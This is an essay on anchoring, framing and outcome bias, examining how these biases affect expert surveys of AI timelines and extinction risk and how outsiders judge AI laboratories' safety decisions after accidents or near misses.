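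The evidence for adjustment is stronger when people choose their own starting point. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, knowing that the answer is lower. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reports that people adjust from anchors like this and tend to stop too soon, but do not adjust from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies. However, FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed and one mixed replication of a related study. The anchoring effect replicated, but conditions that should have changed how far people adjusted, such as doing a second task at the same time, made no difference.

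People may adjust too little from an anchor partly because they dislike large adjustments. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) used the last digit of people's phone numbers to vary which adjustments looked extreme, and found that people avoided those adjustments even though the digit was plainly random. No single explanation fits all these results, and different kinds of anchoring may well have different causes.

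### What repeats and what does not

The evidence for anchoring is much stronger when people have to think about the number. In the first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to 36 groups of people around the world. All four questions showed a significant effect in every group. The difference between answers given after high and low anchors ranged from a $d$ of 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born in the United States each day. The recent replications of hindsight bias found smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.60.

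The original study's $d$ was 0.93, lower than the replication's, but Klein and colleagues note that this figure came from a different design and was an average over 15 questions. A LessWrong post, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, compares the answers themselves and finds a smaller gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups in the replication on every question. For the population of Chicago, the typical answers after low and high anchors were 600,000 and 5.05 million in the original, but 1.03 million and 3 million in the replication.

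The post also points out that Many Labs told people, truthfully, that the quantity was above or below the anchor, instead of asking them to compare the two. Someone who hears that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high may reasonably assume that nobody would mention 2,000 feet unless the answer was somewhere near it. People who know little about a quantity should also give more weight to a hint, which fits the large effect for births and the smaller one for a familiar distance. Many Labs shows beyond reasonable doubt that such numbers move estimates, but it doesn't show how much of that movement is a mistake.

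The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when people don't have to consider the number. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that incidental numbers, such as the one in a phone's model name, influenced estimates of its sales. When *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment, the effect fell from a $d$ of 0.30 to 0.04, which could be due to chance. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* records a second failed replication, in which Shanks and colleagues (2020) found strong anchoring of the standard kind but none from incidental numbers. They suggest that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the anchor. This weakens Yudkowsky's case that films anchor judgements about AI, because viewers of *The Terminator* don't normally have to judge whether its date for the machines' uprising is too early or too late.

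A commenter on the LessWrong post described a contrary case from a forecasting workshop with about a dozen people. The organisers had printed a large number in the corner of half the answer sheets, where a page number would go, and a small number on the rest. The first group's average forecast was roughly ten times the second's. With about six people in each group, one extreme answer can produce that gap, and the commenter was giving its size from memory.

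Experiments in which people have to consider an obviously irrelevant number have had mixed results. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for a cordless keyboard, a bottle of wine and other goods. They then asked for the most each student would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Bergman and colleagues found much the same in a similar study. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, whom Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects on prices, and Ioannidis and Offerman found none.

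In both unsuccessful studies, researchers rolled dice in front of the participants, who may have ignored the numbers because they could see that they were random. Another possible explanation, raised in the LessWrong post, is that people were selling instead of buying, but Fudenberg and colleagues report very weak effects for both buying and selling. The dice are a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because about a third of participants in an experiment by Chapman and Johnson thought the digits of their social security numbers were informative, and they followed the digits less closely than the others did.

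### Estate agents and judges

Northcraft and Neale (1987) showed estate agents and amateurs one of four listing prices for the same house. The prices ranged from $65,900 to $83,900, or from 12% below the real listing price of $74,900 to 12% above it. Both groups valued the house more highly when they saw a higher price. Strack and Mussweiler point out that insufficient adjustment explains this poorly, because all four prices were plausible and an agent had no reason to adjust away from any of them.

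Relying on the listing price may not have been a mistake, either, because a listing price is normally good evidence, chosen by someone who knew the house and the local market. The experiment shows that the agents could not value the house precisely enough on their own to notice that the listing price was false.

*Anchoring effect*, a chapter on the subject, opens with a judge who finds the evidence in a rape case mixed and keeps thinking of the prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison. A prosecutor is hardly neutral but does know the case, so the demand carries some information. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used an anchor that carried none. Legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a defendant in an invented case, and those who rolled higher numbers gave longer sentences, despite their legal experience. Because the case was invented,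 the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom.

Knowing the answer should protect people from anchoring. Someone who knows that the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long doesn't need to estimate its length from an anchor. Experience in a field may not give the same protection, because an experienced judge knows the usual range of sentences but may still be unsure where in that range a particular case belongs. Anchoring can occur even when people have first-hand knowledge. *What have I just done?* found that anchors affected people's judgements of their own recent behaviour. Experts forecasting an event that has never happened can't know the answer, so we have little reason to expect their expertise to make them immune to anchoring.

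### Would a random number do the same?

People who change an estimate after seeing a number may be using it as a base rate, which is how often something happens in a relevant group, rather than anchoring on it. For example, Tversky and Kahneman told people that a group of 100 professionals had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Those who then gave a 70% chance that a person picked from the group was an engineer were reasoning correctly. People may also change an estimate because they are deferring to a crowd that knows more than they do.

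A useful test for anchoring is whether an estimate still moves when people know the number is random. Researchers can run it with three groups of forecasters. Suppose the first group sees no number and gives a median date of 2048 for some event. The second group first considers 2070, knowing that a computer picked it at random, and gives a median of 2052. The third considers 2070 after learning that it is the median forecast of 50 specialists, and gives a median of 2060. The 4-year shift in the second group is anchoring, and the further 8 years in the third group are a response to the specialists' forecast.

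Those 8 years may still be too many. If the specialists know little, some of the deference to them also goes beyond what their information warrants, and the test can't detect that. Deference and anchoring are also hard to separate in the redwood experiment. Röseler and colleagues presented each anchor as another participant's answer, so part of its large effect may have been ordinary respect for someone else's guess.

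The test also needs changing when the starting point is real evidence, such as last year's benchmark score, because replacing that score with a random number would remove the evidence. Researchers can instead give everyone the same facts and vary which one comes first, as in the multiplication experiment.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by asking an equivalent question in a different form. Unlike anchoring, it doesn't require an extra number. In a well-known problem that Many Labs also repeated, a disease threatens 600 people. More people choose a programme that will certainly save 200 when its outcome is described as 200 people living than when it is described as 400 people dying. There is no anchor to randomise, so researchers need to check whether the two versions mean the same thing.

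Some framing effects are probably also anchoring effects. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people had to name a value with 9 to 1 odds of being too high, or of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds themselves. Their median answer was 3 to 1, when it should also have been 9 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the first group started from a best guess and didn't move far enough from it, while the second started from even odds, or from the value in the question, and also moved too little. The first way of asking made people overconfident, as events they gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second made them too cautious, as events they gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Surveys of AI researchers have used both ways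 of asking.

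## Anchors in AI timelines and risk estimates

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, and it asks about dates in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. A random half gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within fixed numbers of years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person answered in the same form throughout.

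Respondents to both forms are asked for points on the same curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" in one form and "50%" in the other. The median answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) did not match in this way.

| People who gave years | Median | People who gave probabilities | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
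| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

One group put the 50% chance 20 years away and the other 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves for each group, which gave 17 and 34 years. The groups also disagreed widely about a single job, retail sales. Among people who gave years, 85% put the 50% chance within 20 years. If the two forms of the question were interchangeable, most of those who gave probabilities should have answered above 50% for 20 years, but their median was exactly 50%.

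Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the groups held different views, so this is a framing effect. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern from 2016, among both AI experts and online workers, and says nobody knows which form gives more reliable answers.

Anchoring on even odds can't explain why people who gave probabilities answered differently from people who gave years. Tversky and Kahneman explained a similar difference by saying that people who give odds start from even odds and move too little. Here, that would have pulled the probabilities towards 50%, making them too high for early dates, but they were lower than the other group's. People who gave years put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, and a straight line between those points passes through about 23% at 10 years. People who gave a probability for 10 years said 10%.

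The listed dates might still act as anchors in another way. People may give the earliest date on a list a low probability and the latest a high one, whatever the dates are. Researchers could check by asking one group for probabilities within 5, 10 and 20 years and another for probabilities within 20, 40 and 80. If the groups give different probabilities for 20 years, the list is influencing them. Grace and colleagues changed the form of the question but not the dates in it, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others.

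The framing effect of 17 years is larger than the 13-year change in the survey's combined HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. The wording didn't cause that change, because both editions used both forms of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing a date from one survey with a probability from another, however, can mislead.

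### All tasks and all occupations

A second comparison in the survey shows a much larger gap. Some participants forecast HLMI, which concerns every task, while others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
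|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers behind them in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

In 2023, the median chance respondents gave of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years was 30%, while the median for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 2%. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. On that reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Both figures come from people who gave probabilities, so the form of the question can't explain the gap.

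Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can explain very little of the gap. For disruption to explain the whole fall from 30% to 2%, people would have to think there was about a 93% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI within 20 years.

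The other difference, the questions that came first, is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, people estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. A late date for that job could anchor the FAOL forecast. But the job is also the right thing to consider, since full automation can't arrive before machines can do the hardest job. People forecasting HLMI had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks. If so, the earlier questions corrected an oversight, and the HLMI dates need explaining instead. A future edition of the survey could ask some people to name and date the hardest task before they forecast HLMI. If their forecasts moved towards the FAOL dates, the preceding questions would be the likely cause of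 the gap.

Many respondents may also have misunderstood FAOL. Sarma and colleagues, specialists reviewing the field, describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's definition. Busy researchers filling in the questionnaire could have made the same mistake. Adamczewski found that estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts showed no such split. Two readings of the question would produce this pattern, though sincere disagreement about the hardest jobs might as well.

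So the gap probably reflects both a real difference in what respondents took the questions to mean and an effect of the earlier questions. There is no good evidence that an arbitrary number influenced anyone's answer.

The gap matters because later forecasters mostly hear the HLMI figures, which Adamczewski found had been reported far more widely than the FAOL figures. Someone who has heard only "2047" may not know that people from the same survey gave 2116 when asked about occupations. Adamczewski's combined analysis of the 2023 answers gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, and he advises against reducing the results to a single year.

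### Extinction as a percentage and as odds

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked about the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When they asked about future AI advances causing it, 47% of people gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% when they asked about human inability to control AI causing it. The second cause is a narrower case of the first and can't be more probable, so the small rise is either chance or a framing effect.

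The medians make the difference look bigger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median was 5% on three questions about such outcomes and 10% on one. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them give at least 10%. Portfolio reports that the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 edition, but this may also reflect only a small shift in answers. Across the three extinction wordings, the share giving at least 10% was about 47% in 2023, weighting each wording by its number of respondents, and 51% in 2024.

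AI Impacts considers the finding robust because the different questions produced similar answers. But people answered all of them in percentages, and a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the format greatly affects answers, at least among the public. Yarrow, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts the result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*. When people were asked in 2023 for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they were asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

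| | Without example odds | With example odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Unknown |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Unknown | 1 in 15 million |

The researchers changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Perhaps the new format alone lowered the median by a factor of 100 and the examples lowered it by a further factor of 7,500. The reverse is equally possible, or the examples might work only when people have an easy way to write very small numbers. Results for the new format without the examples, and for the old format with them, would settle this.

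Either change could plausibly matter. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage. Few people would think to write 0.0000067%, the equivalent of 1 in 15 million, unprompted. That would be a framing effect, not anchoring. The examples could inform people, since most have little sense of how rare a one-in-a-million event is. They could also be anchors, if people started from the odds of a lightning strike and stayed too close to them. To find out, researchers could show one group only rare events and another only fairly common ones, such as 1 in 50. If the answers followed the examples, the examples would be shifting people's estimates as well as explaining the scale.

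An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller for the experts and superforecasters in its tournament, because most experts already had opinions on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both reasons are sensible, but an effect much smaller than the public's 750,000-fold change could still matter. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference. On a logarithmic scale, an eightfold change is only about 15% of the public's change, so a format effect of that relative size among experts would be as large as the whole disagreement between the two groups. An expert with a settled opinion may also have formed it in percentages, in which case her answer might stay the same in a new format without being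 any more accurate.

Connacher Murphy, who works at the Institute, regards the result as a problem in measuring low probabilities more than a matter of phrasing. There is little reason to expect a similar effect in forecasts of whether HLMI will arrive within 20 years, because a 30% chance is about as easy to write as "1 in 3".

### What counts as slow progress

Murphy was replying to Yarrow's main complaint, about the Institute's panel of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Institute reports how the panel divided its forecasts between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, and plan and book a family's week away. Some homes have robots that can slowly load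 a dishwasher. Nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from people.

Yarrow thought the "slow" future was already close to artificial general intelligence, and objected that panellists could not choose little or no progress. Calling this future "slow" could anchor them, because it suggests that anything less is hardly worth considering. She later added that Metaculus forecasters, whom she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect comparable household robots until 2032.

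Murphy answered that the question asked which scenario would match best, so a panellist who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. The question was not meant to cover extreme possibilities, and other questions in the survey did allow for very low progress. Some people had told the Institute that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, added that strong anchoring should have made the answers to this question inconsistent with the answers to the others, and he saw no sign of that. He also noted that panellists had given the slow scenario only 28%, which suggested that they did not think it described much progress.

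Yarrow had a good reply to that last argument. If most panellists had chosen the slow scenario, someone could have said they had seen through the framing. If neither a high nor a low figure could count as evidence of bias, the figure can't be evidence against it. Tereick's argument about mismatches is better because it could have been shown to be wrong, but someone has to compare the questions in detail to check it. Yarrow tried briefly and found them hard to match.

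The results can't show whether anchoring occurred, since they come from a single version of the scenarios. The robot forecast suggests that the slow scenario may be too ambitious, but an ambitious scenario need not change anyone's expectations. A fair test would give half the panel a new set of scenarios, in which progress stalls in the slow scenario and the old slow scenario becomes the moderate one. Both halves would then forecast something concrete, such as a benchmark score, because "slow" would mean something different to each half. A difference between their forecasts would show that the scenarios had influenced them. Murphy said the Institute was testing framing within the panel and would publish more about it.

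The same question had a separate fault, which was clearly one of meaning. The Institute first reported predicted shares of the panel as probabilities. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance that almost nobody will. The most likely share is then 100%, but the average across both outcomes is about 51%, and she could reasonably write either number. One of the panel's forecasters admitted that he had misunderstood the figures. The Institute corrected its wording in December 2025, in the report and in its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

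### An old revenue figure

The AI Digest survey for 2025 gave forecasters an outdated reference figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The table shows how much of the forecasters' large underestimate the old figure could explain.

| Starting revenue | Growth over the year | Revenue at the end of 2025 | Shortfall |
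|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4 times (implied by the median forecast) | $16 billion | $14.4 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3 times | $19.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| $6.4 billion | about 4.8 times (what happened) | $30.4 billion | None |

Many forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. Depending on the assumed growth rate, the old figure accounts for about a fifth to two-fifths of the shortfall, and underestimating growth accounts for the rest.

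Epoch AI says that forecasters may have "anchored" on the old figure of $4.7 billion, but most of them probably didn't anchor in the psychological sense. A forecaster who trusts the organisers' figure and triples it has reasoned properly from a bad input. She would be anchoring if she knew the true figure and still gave a lower forecast because she had seen the old one.

The survey's benchmark questions could provide a better test. When the survey opened, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. A few weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the organisers raised the reference figure to 71.7%, but some forecasters had already reasoned from 55%. The same announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best RE-Bench score only from 0.60 to 0.61. The organisers could compare forecasts made before and after the change. If people rely heavily on the latest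 score, later forecasts should be much higher on FrontierMath and about the same on RE-Bench. A similar rise on both would suggest that later participants were just more optimistic. Even a clear result would not prove anchoring, because o3's score was new evidence and people should have raised their forecasts in response.

The survey's median forecasts moved too little from the current figure for revenue, OSWorld and Cybench, but too far for SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. The results as a whole therefore don't suggest that people stay too close to the current figure either.

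### Reference points that forecasters choose

Forecasters often choose a starting point on purpose. For many questions in the AI Digest survey, that starting point was the recent trend, and several forecasters who ignored it did badly. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, a common mistake was to call the benchmark hard without extending its past scores. On RE-Bench, the result was 1.13, and people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to stay closer to past rates of improvement. Some others forecast more than 1.82, and would have done better if they had also considered the highest possible score, which was about 1.82.

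Independent groups can seem to agree for good reasons when they have only started from the same number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public gave very different dates for METR's eight-hour mark, yet all three median forecasts for the end of the year were about double the record at the time. Everyone may have started from that record and doubled it, but people reasoning well could produce the same pattern, because a current record is much better evidence about the next eight months than about the 2030s.

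In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used "biological anchors" as deliberate reference points for estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One was the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up. Another, far larger, was the computation done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She then estimated when someone would be able to afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Grace and colleagues give the resulting median as 2052.

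Here an "anchor" is a comparison that people can argue for or against. The brain is evidence about AI only if there is good reason to think that training a machine takes a comparable amount of computation. Someone who rejects that reason should change the assumption and recalculate. If she instead adds a few years to 2052 to be cautious, her estimate still depends on a number whose supporting argument she has rejected. Cotra herself did not keep the model's date; Grace and colleagues list her 2022 judgement as 2040.

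They also list other models, with medians of 2064 for one based on copying a human brain in software, after 2100 for two more, and after 3000 for one that counts scientific insights. A forecaster who reads about Cotra's model first might settle on an earlier date than one who reads the same material in the opposite order. That difference would be anchoring, because both forecasters would have the same evidence, just as the students had the same eight numbers to multiply.

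Published medians are harder to judge, because they contain other people's knowledge and other people's mistakes. A newcomer to AI should probably move a long way towards the median of 2,000 researchers. The trouble starts when a survey's respondents have all seen the result of the last one. Suppose the published median is $M_0$, the respondents' own evidence supports a date $T$, and each of them gives weight $w$ to the latest published median and the rest to $T$. After $n$ surveys, the median is

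$$M_n = T + w^n (M_0 - T)$$

If the first survey's median is 2047, the evidence supports 2035, and respondents to each later survey give equal weight to the evidence and the previous median, the next three medians will be 2041, 2038 and about 2036 or 2037. Readers would see timelines shorten with each survey and assume that new evidence kept arriving, although none had arrived since before the first of those three surveys. Respondents would also be counting earlier respondents' opinions again in each survey.

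The real medians for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047 and then to 2042, which is the pattern this formula gives. Researchers responding sensibly to a run of impressive systems would also produce that pattern, and ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Three dates are too few to tell which explanation is right. Copying is a little harder in this survey because respondents give a number of years or a probability, not a calendar date. Round numbers may influence answers more than anything AI Impacts has published. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median times until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years.

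When the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast 2026, it showed them last year's median forecasts beside the actual results. Forecasters could see that the crowd had been about right on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which gave them some idea of how far to trust it on each. They might still overcorrect by raising their revenue forecasts only because last year's median was too low. One year of unusually fast growth is weak evidence that the crowd will be too low again.

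## Outcome bias and the judging of AI safety decisions

People who judge decisions often give a single result too much weight, as a forecaster does when she raises her revenue estimate only because last year's was too low. AI laboratories decide which models to release, which tests to run and how much to spend on security, and outsiders mostly judge those decisions after learning what happened next. Some of their verdicts show outcome bias. The critic in the invented case, for example, condemned the laboratory's choice to wait only because the model went on to score 83%.

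### Doctors and gamblers

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five 1988 experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read this case at two different points in a series of 15, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. They rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), and the instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking behind it.

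The physician faced the same odds both times. If patients who survive the operation have a life expectancy of 70, the man could expect to live an average of 13.8 more years with it (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it. Yet the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of matching cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version of each case, because many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it.

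With gambles, there is less reason to suspect that the person deciding knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel decided every result and that the man choosing knew nothing relevant that they didn't. He could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. This time the rating scale ran from −30 to 30.

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
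|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| 80% chance of $300 | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |

The gamble was worth $240 on average, but people rated it 14 points higher when it won than when it lost. When the man chose the safe option instead, people rated that choice higher if the gamble would have failed.

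Outcome bias can also lead people to trust the worse of two decision-makers. In another experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for them both, with each to receive $20 if the top card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mixture in the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. In one version both cards were red, and in another neither was. A red card suggests that the unknown deck is mostly red, so the classmate who won should have stayed with it, while the one who lost was right to switch. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

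People showed outcome bias even when they thought results should not count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first experiment whether results ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven showed the bias anyway. Two of the eight thought the results had influenced them. Four believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher. In a later experiment, many people who said that results should not influence them also thought the results had.

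Outcome bias may arise because a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to support. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to operating than it did before. When Baron and Hershey asked people how much each argument mattered, the answers shifted in this way for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions. Attention therefore explains only part of the effect.

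### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or repeat an earlier answer.

The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The effect size ($d$) was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. In the original experiment, the effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.21, but participants rated both versions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody in either study rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

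Participants in the two studies differed sharply on whether results should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked people to answer this question on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Among them, those who read about a success still gave higher ratings than those who read about a failure ($d = 0.64$, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08).

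So most participants were not breaking a rule they accepted. Some may have been rating the result as well as the decision. Others may have taken the death as a sign that the physician had missed something, which the short description did not rule out. The effect of 1.10 therefore includes some reasonable judgement as well as error. The 44 people who rejected the use of results are better evidence of a mistake, but they are a small group and gave their opinion after learning how the operation went. The gambles remain the clearest evidence, because their results could not reveal anything more about the decision.

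### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence of whether a decision was good when a reviewer knows little about how someone made it. The reviewer still has to judge how much the result should count.

Suppose that careful teams have an accident in 5% of the tests they run and careless teams in 20%. A reviewer who knows nothing about a particular team thinks it is equally likely to be careful or careless. Then the team has an accident. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was careless becomes

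$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.80$$

If the test goes well, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46$$

An accident adds 30 percentage points to the reviewer's suspicion that the team was careless, while a success subtracts only 4. Careless teams avoid an accident four times out of five, so one safe result is very weak evidence of care. It takes about eight successes to cancel the effect of one accident.

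The probability that a team was careless, given that it had an accident, also depends on how common careless teams are. If nine teams in ten are careful, an accident raises that probability only from 10% to 31%, and most accidents happen to careful teams because there are so many more of them. A critic who says that an accident proves carelessness is assuming that carelessness was common to begin with, or that careful teams almost never have accidents.

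Now suppose the reviewer has the team's full records and can see that it was careful. If careful teams have accidents 5% of the time, this accident gives her no reason to change her opinion of the team, unless she is unsure how good its methods were. Hedden's argument about probabilities relies on that doubt. Most outsiders judging an AI laboratory are closer to the first reviewer. They know the result and very little else, so it is reasonable for them to let the result count, but it should count for less as they learn more about what the laboratory did.

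Courts face the same problem. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot and killed a driver who reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. A majority of the appeal judges held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

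*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts should more often admit information that emerged only after the event. An outcome is relevant if it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. For example, if a police officer says that a man was reaching for a gun when the officer shot him, but no gun is found, the officer's account becomes less likely because men who reach for guns usually have them. In the essay's view, though, once the jury has decided what the officer saw, the absence of a gun can't help it judge whether shooting was a reasonable response.

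Most AI safety decisions depend on an estimate of risk. To fault such a decision because of its outcome, a critic must first infer from the outcome that the estimate was wrong, and then from the error that it was unreasonable. Critics often skip the second step. An accident after a forecast of 5% is some evidence that the true risk was higher, but the forecasters may have had no way of knowing that.

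### Blame and luck

Two drivers each look at their phones for two seconds, and one gets home safely while the other hits a child. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this kind of problem moral luck in 1976, and people still disagree about whether the second driver deserves more blame. Someone can blame the second driver more without showing outcome bias, provided they agree that both drove equally badly.

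There are also practical reasons to punish people more when they do more harm. Baron and Hershey point out that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when we do know, punishing according to the harm done may set a clearer precedent for others. Baron and Hershey therefore asked their participants about the quality of the thinking rather than about responsibility.

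An AI laboratory might owe a company compensation for harm caused by a well-planned test, because the laboratory chose to take the risk and the company didn't. But if critics later cite the payment as proof that the test was reckless, they are confusing whether the laboratory owed compensation with whether it planned the test well.

### Near misses

In the worked example, the reviewer counted every test without an accident as a success. Some of those tests may have been near misses, which are events that could well have ended in disaster and by chance did not.

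Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

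How people see a near miss affects whether they take precautions afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why people are often unprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes its finding that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, because people conclude that they can withstand the hazard. She calls the same event a "vulnerable" near miss when people see it as a disaster that almost happened, which makes them more likely to take precautions next time.

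A near miss can be almost as good a reason as an accident to suspect a team of carelessness. Suppose careful teams have near misses in 10% of tests and careless teams in 30%, with the same accident rates as before.

| Result of the test | Careful teams | Careless teams | Chance that the team was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Near miss | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Neither | 85% | 50% | 37% |

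A reviewer who learns only that nobody was harmed should put the chance that the team was careless at 46%. If she also learns that the team narrowly avoided harm, she should put it at 75%. Recording the near miss as a success therefore lowers her estimate when it should rise.

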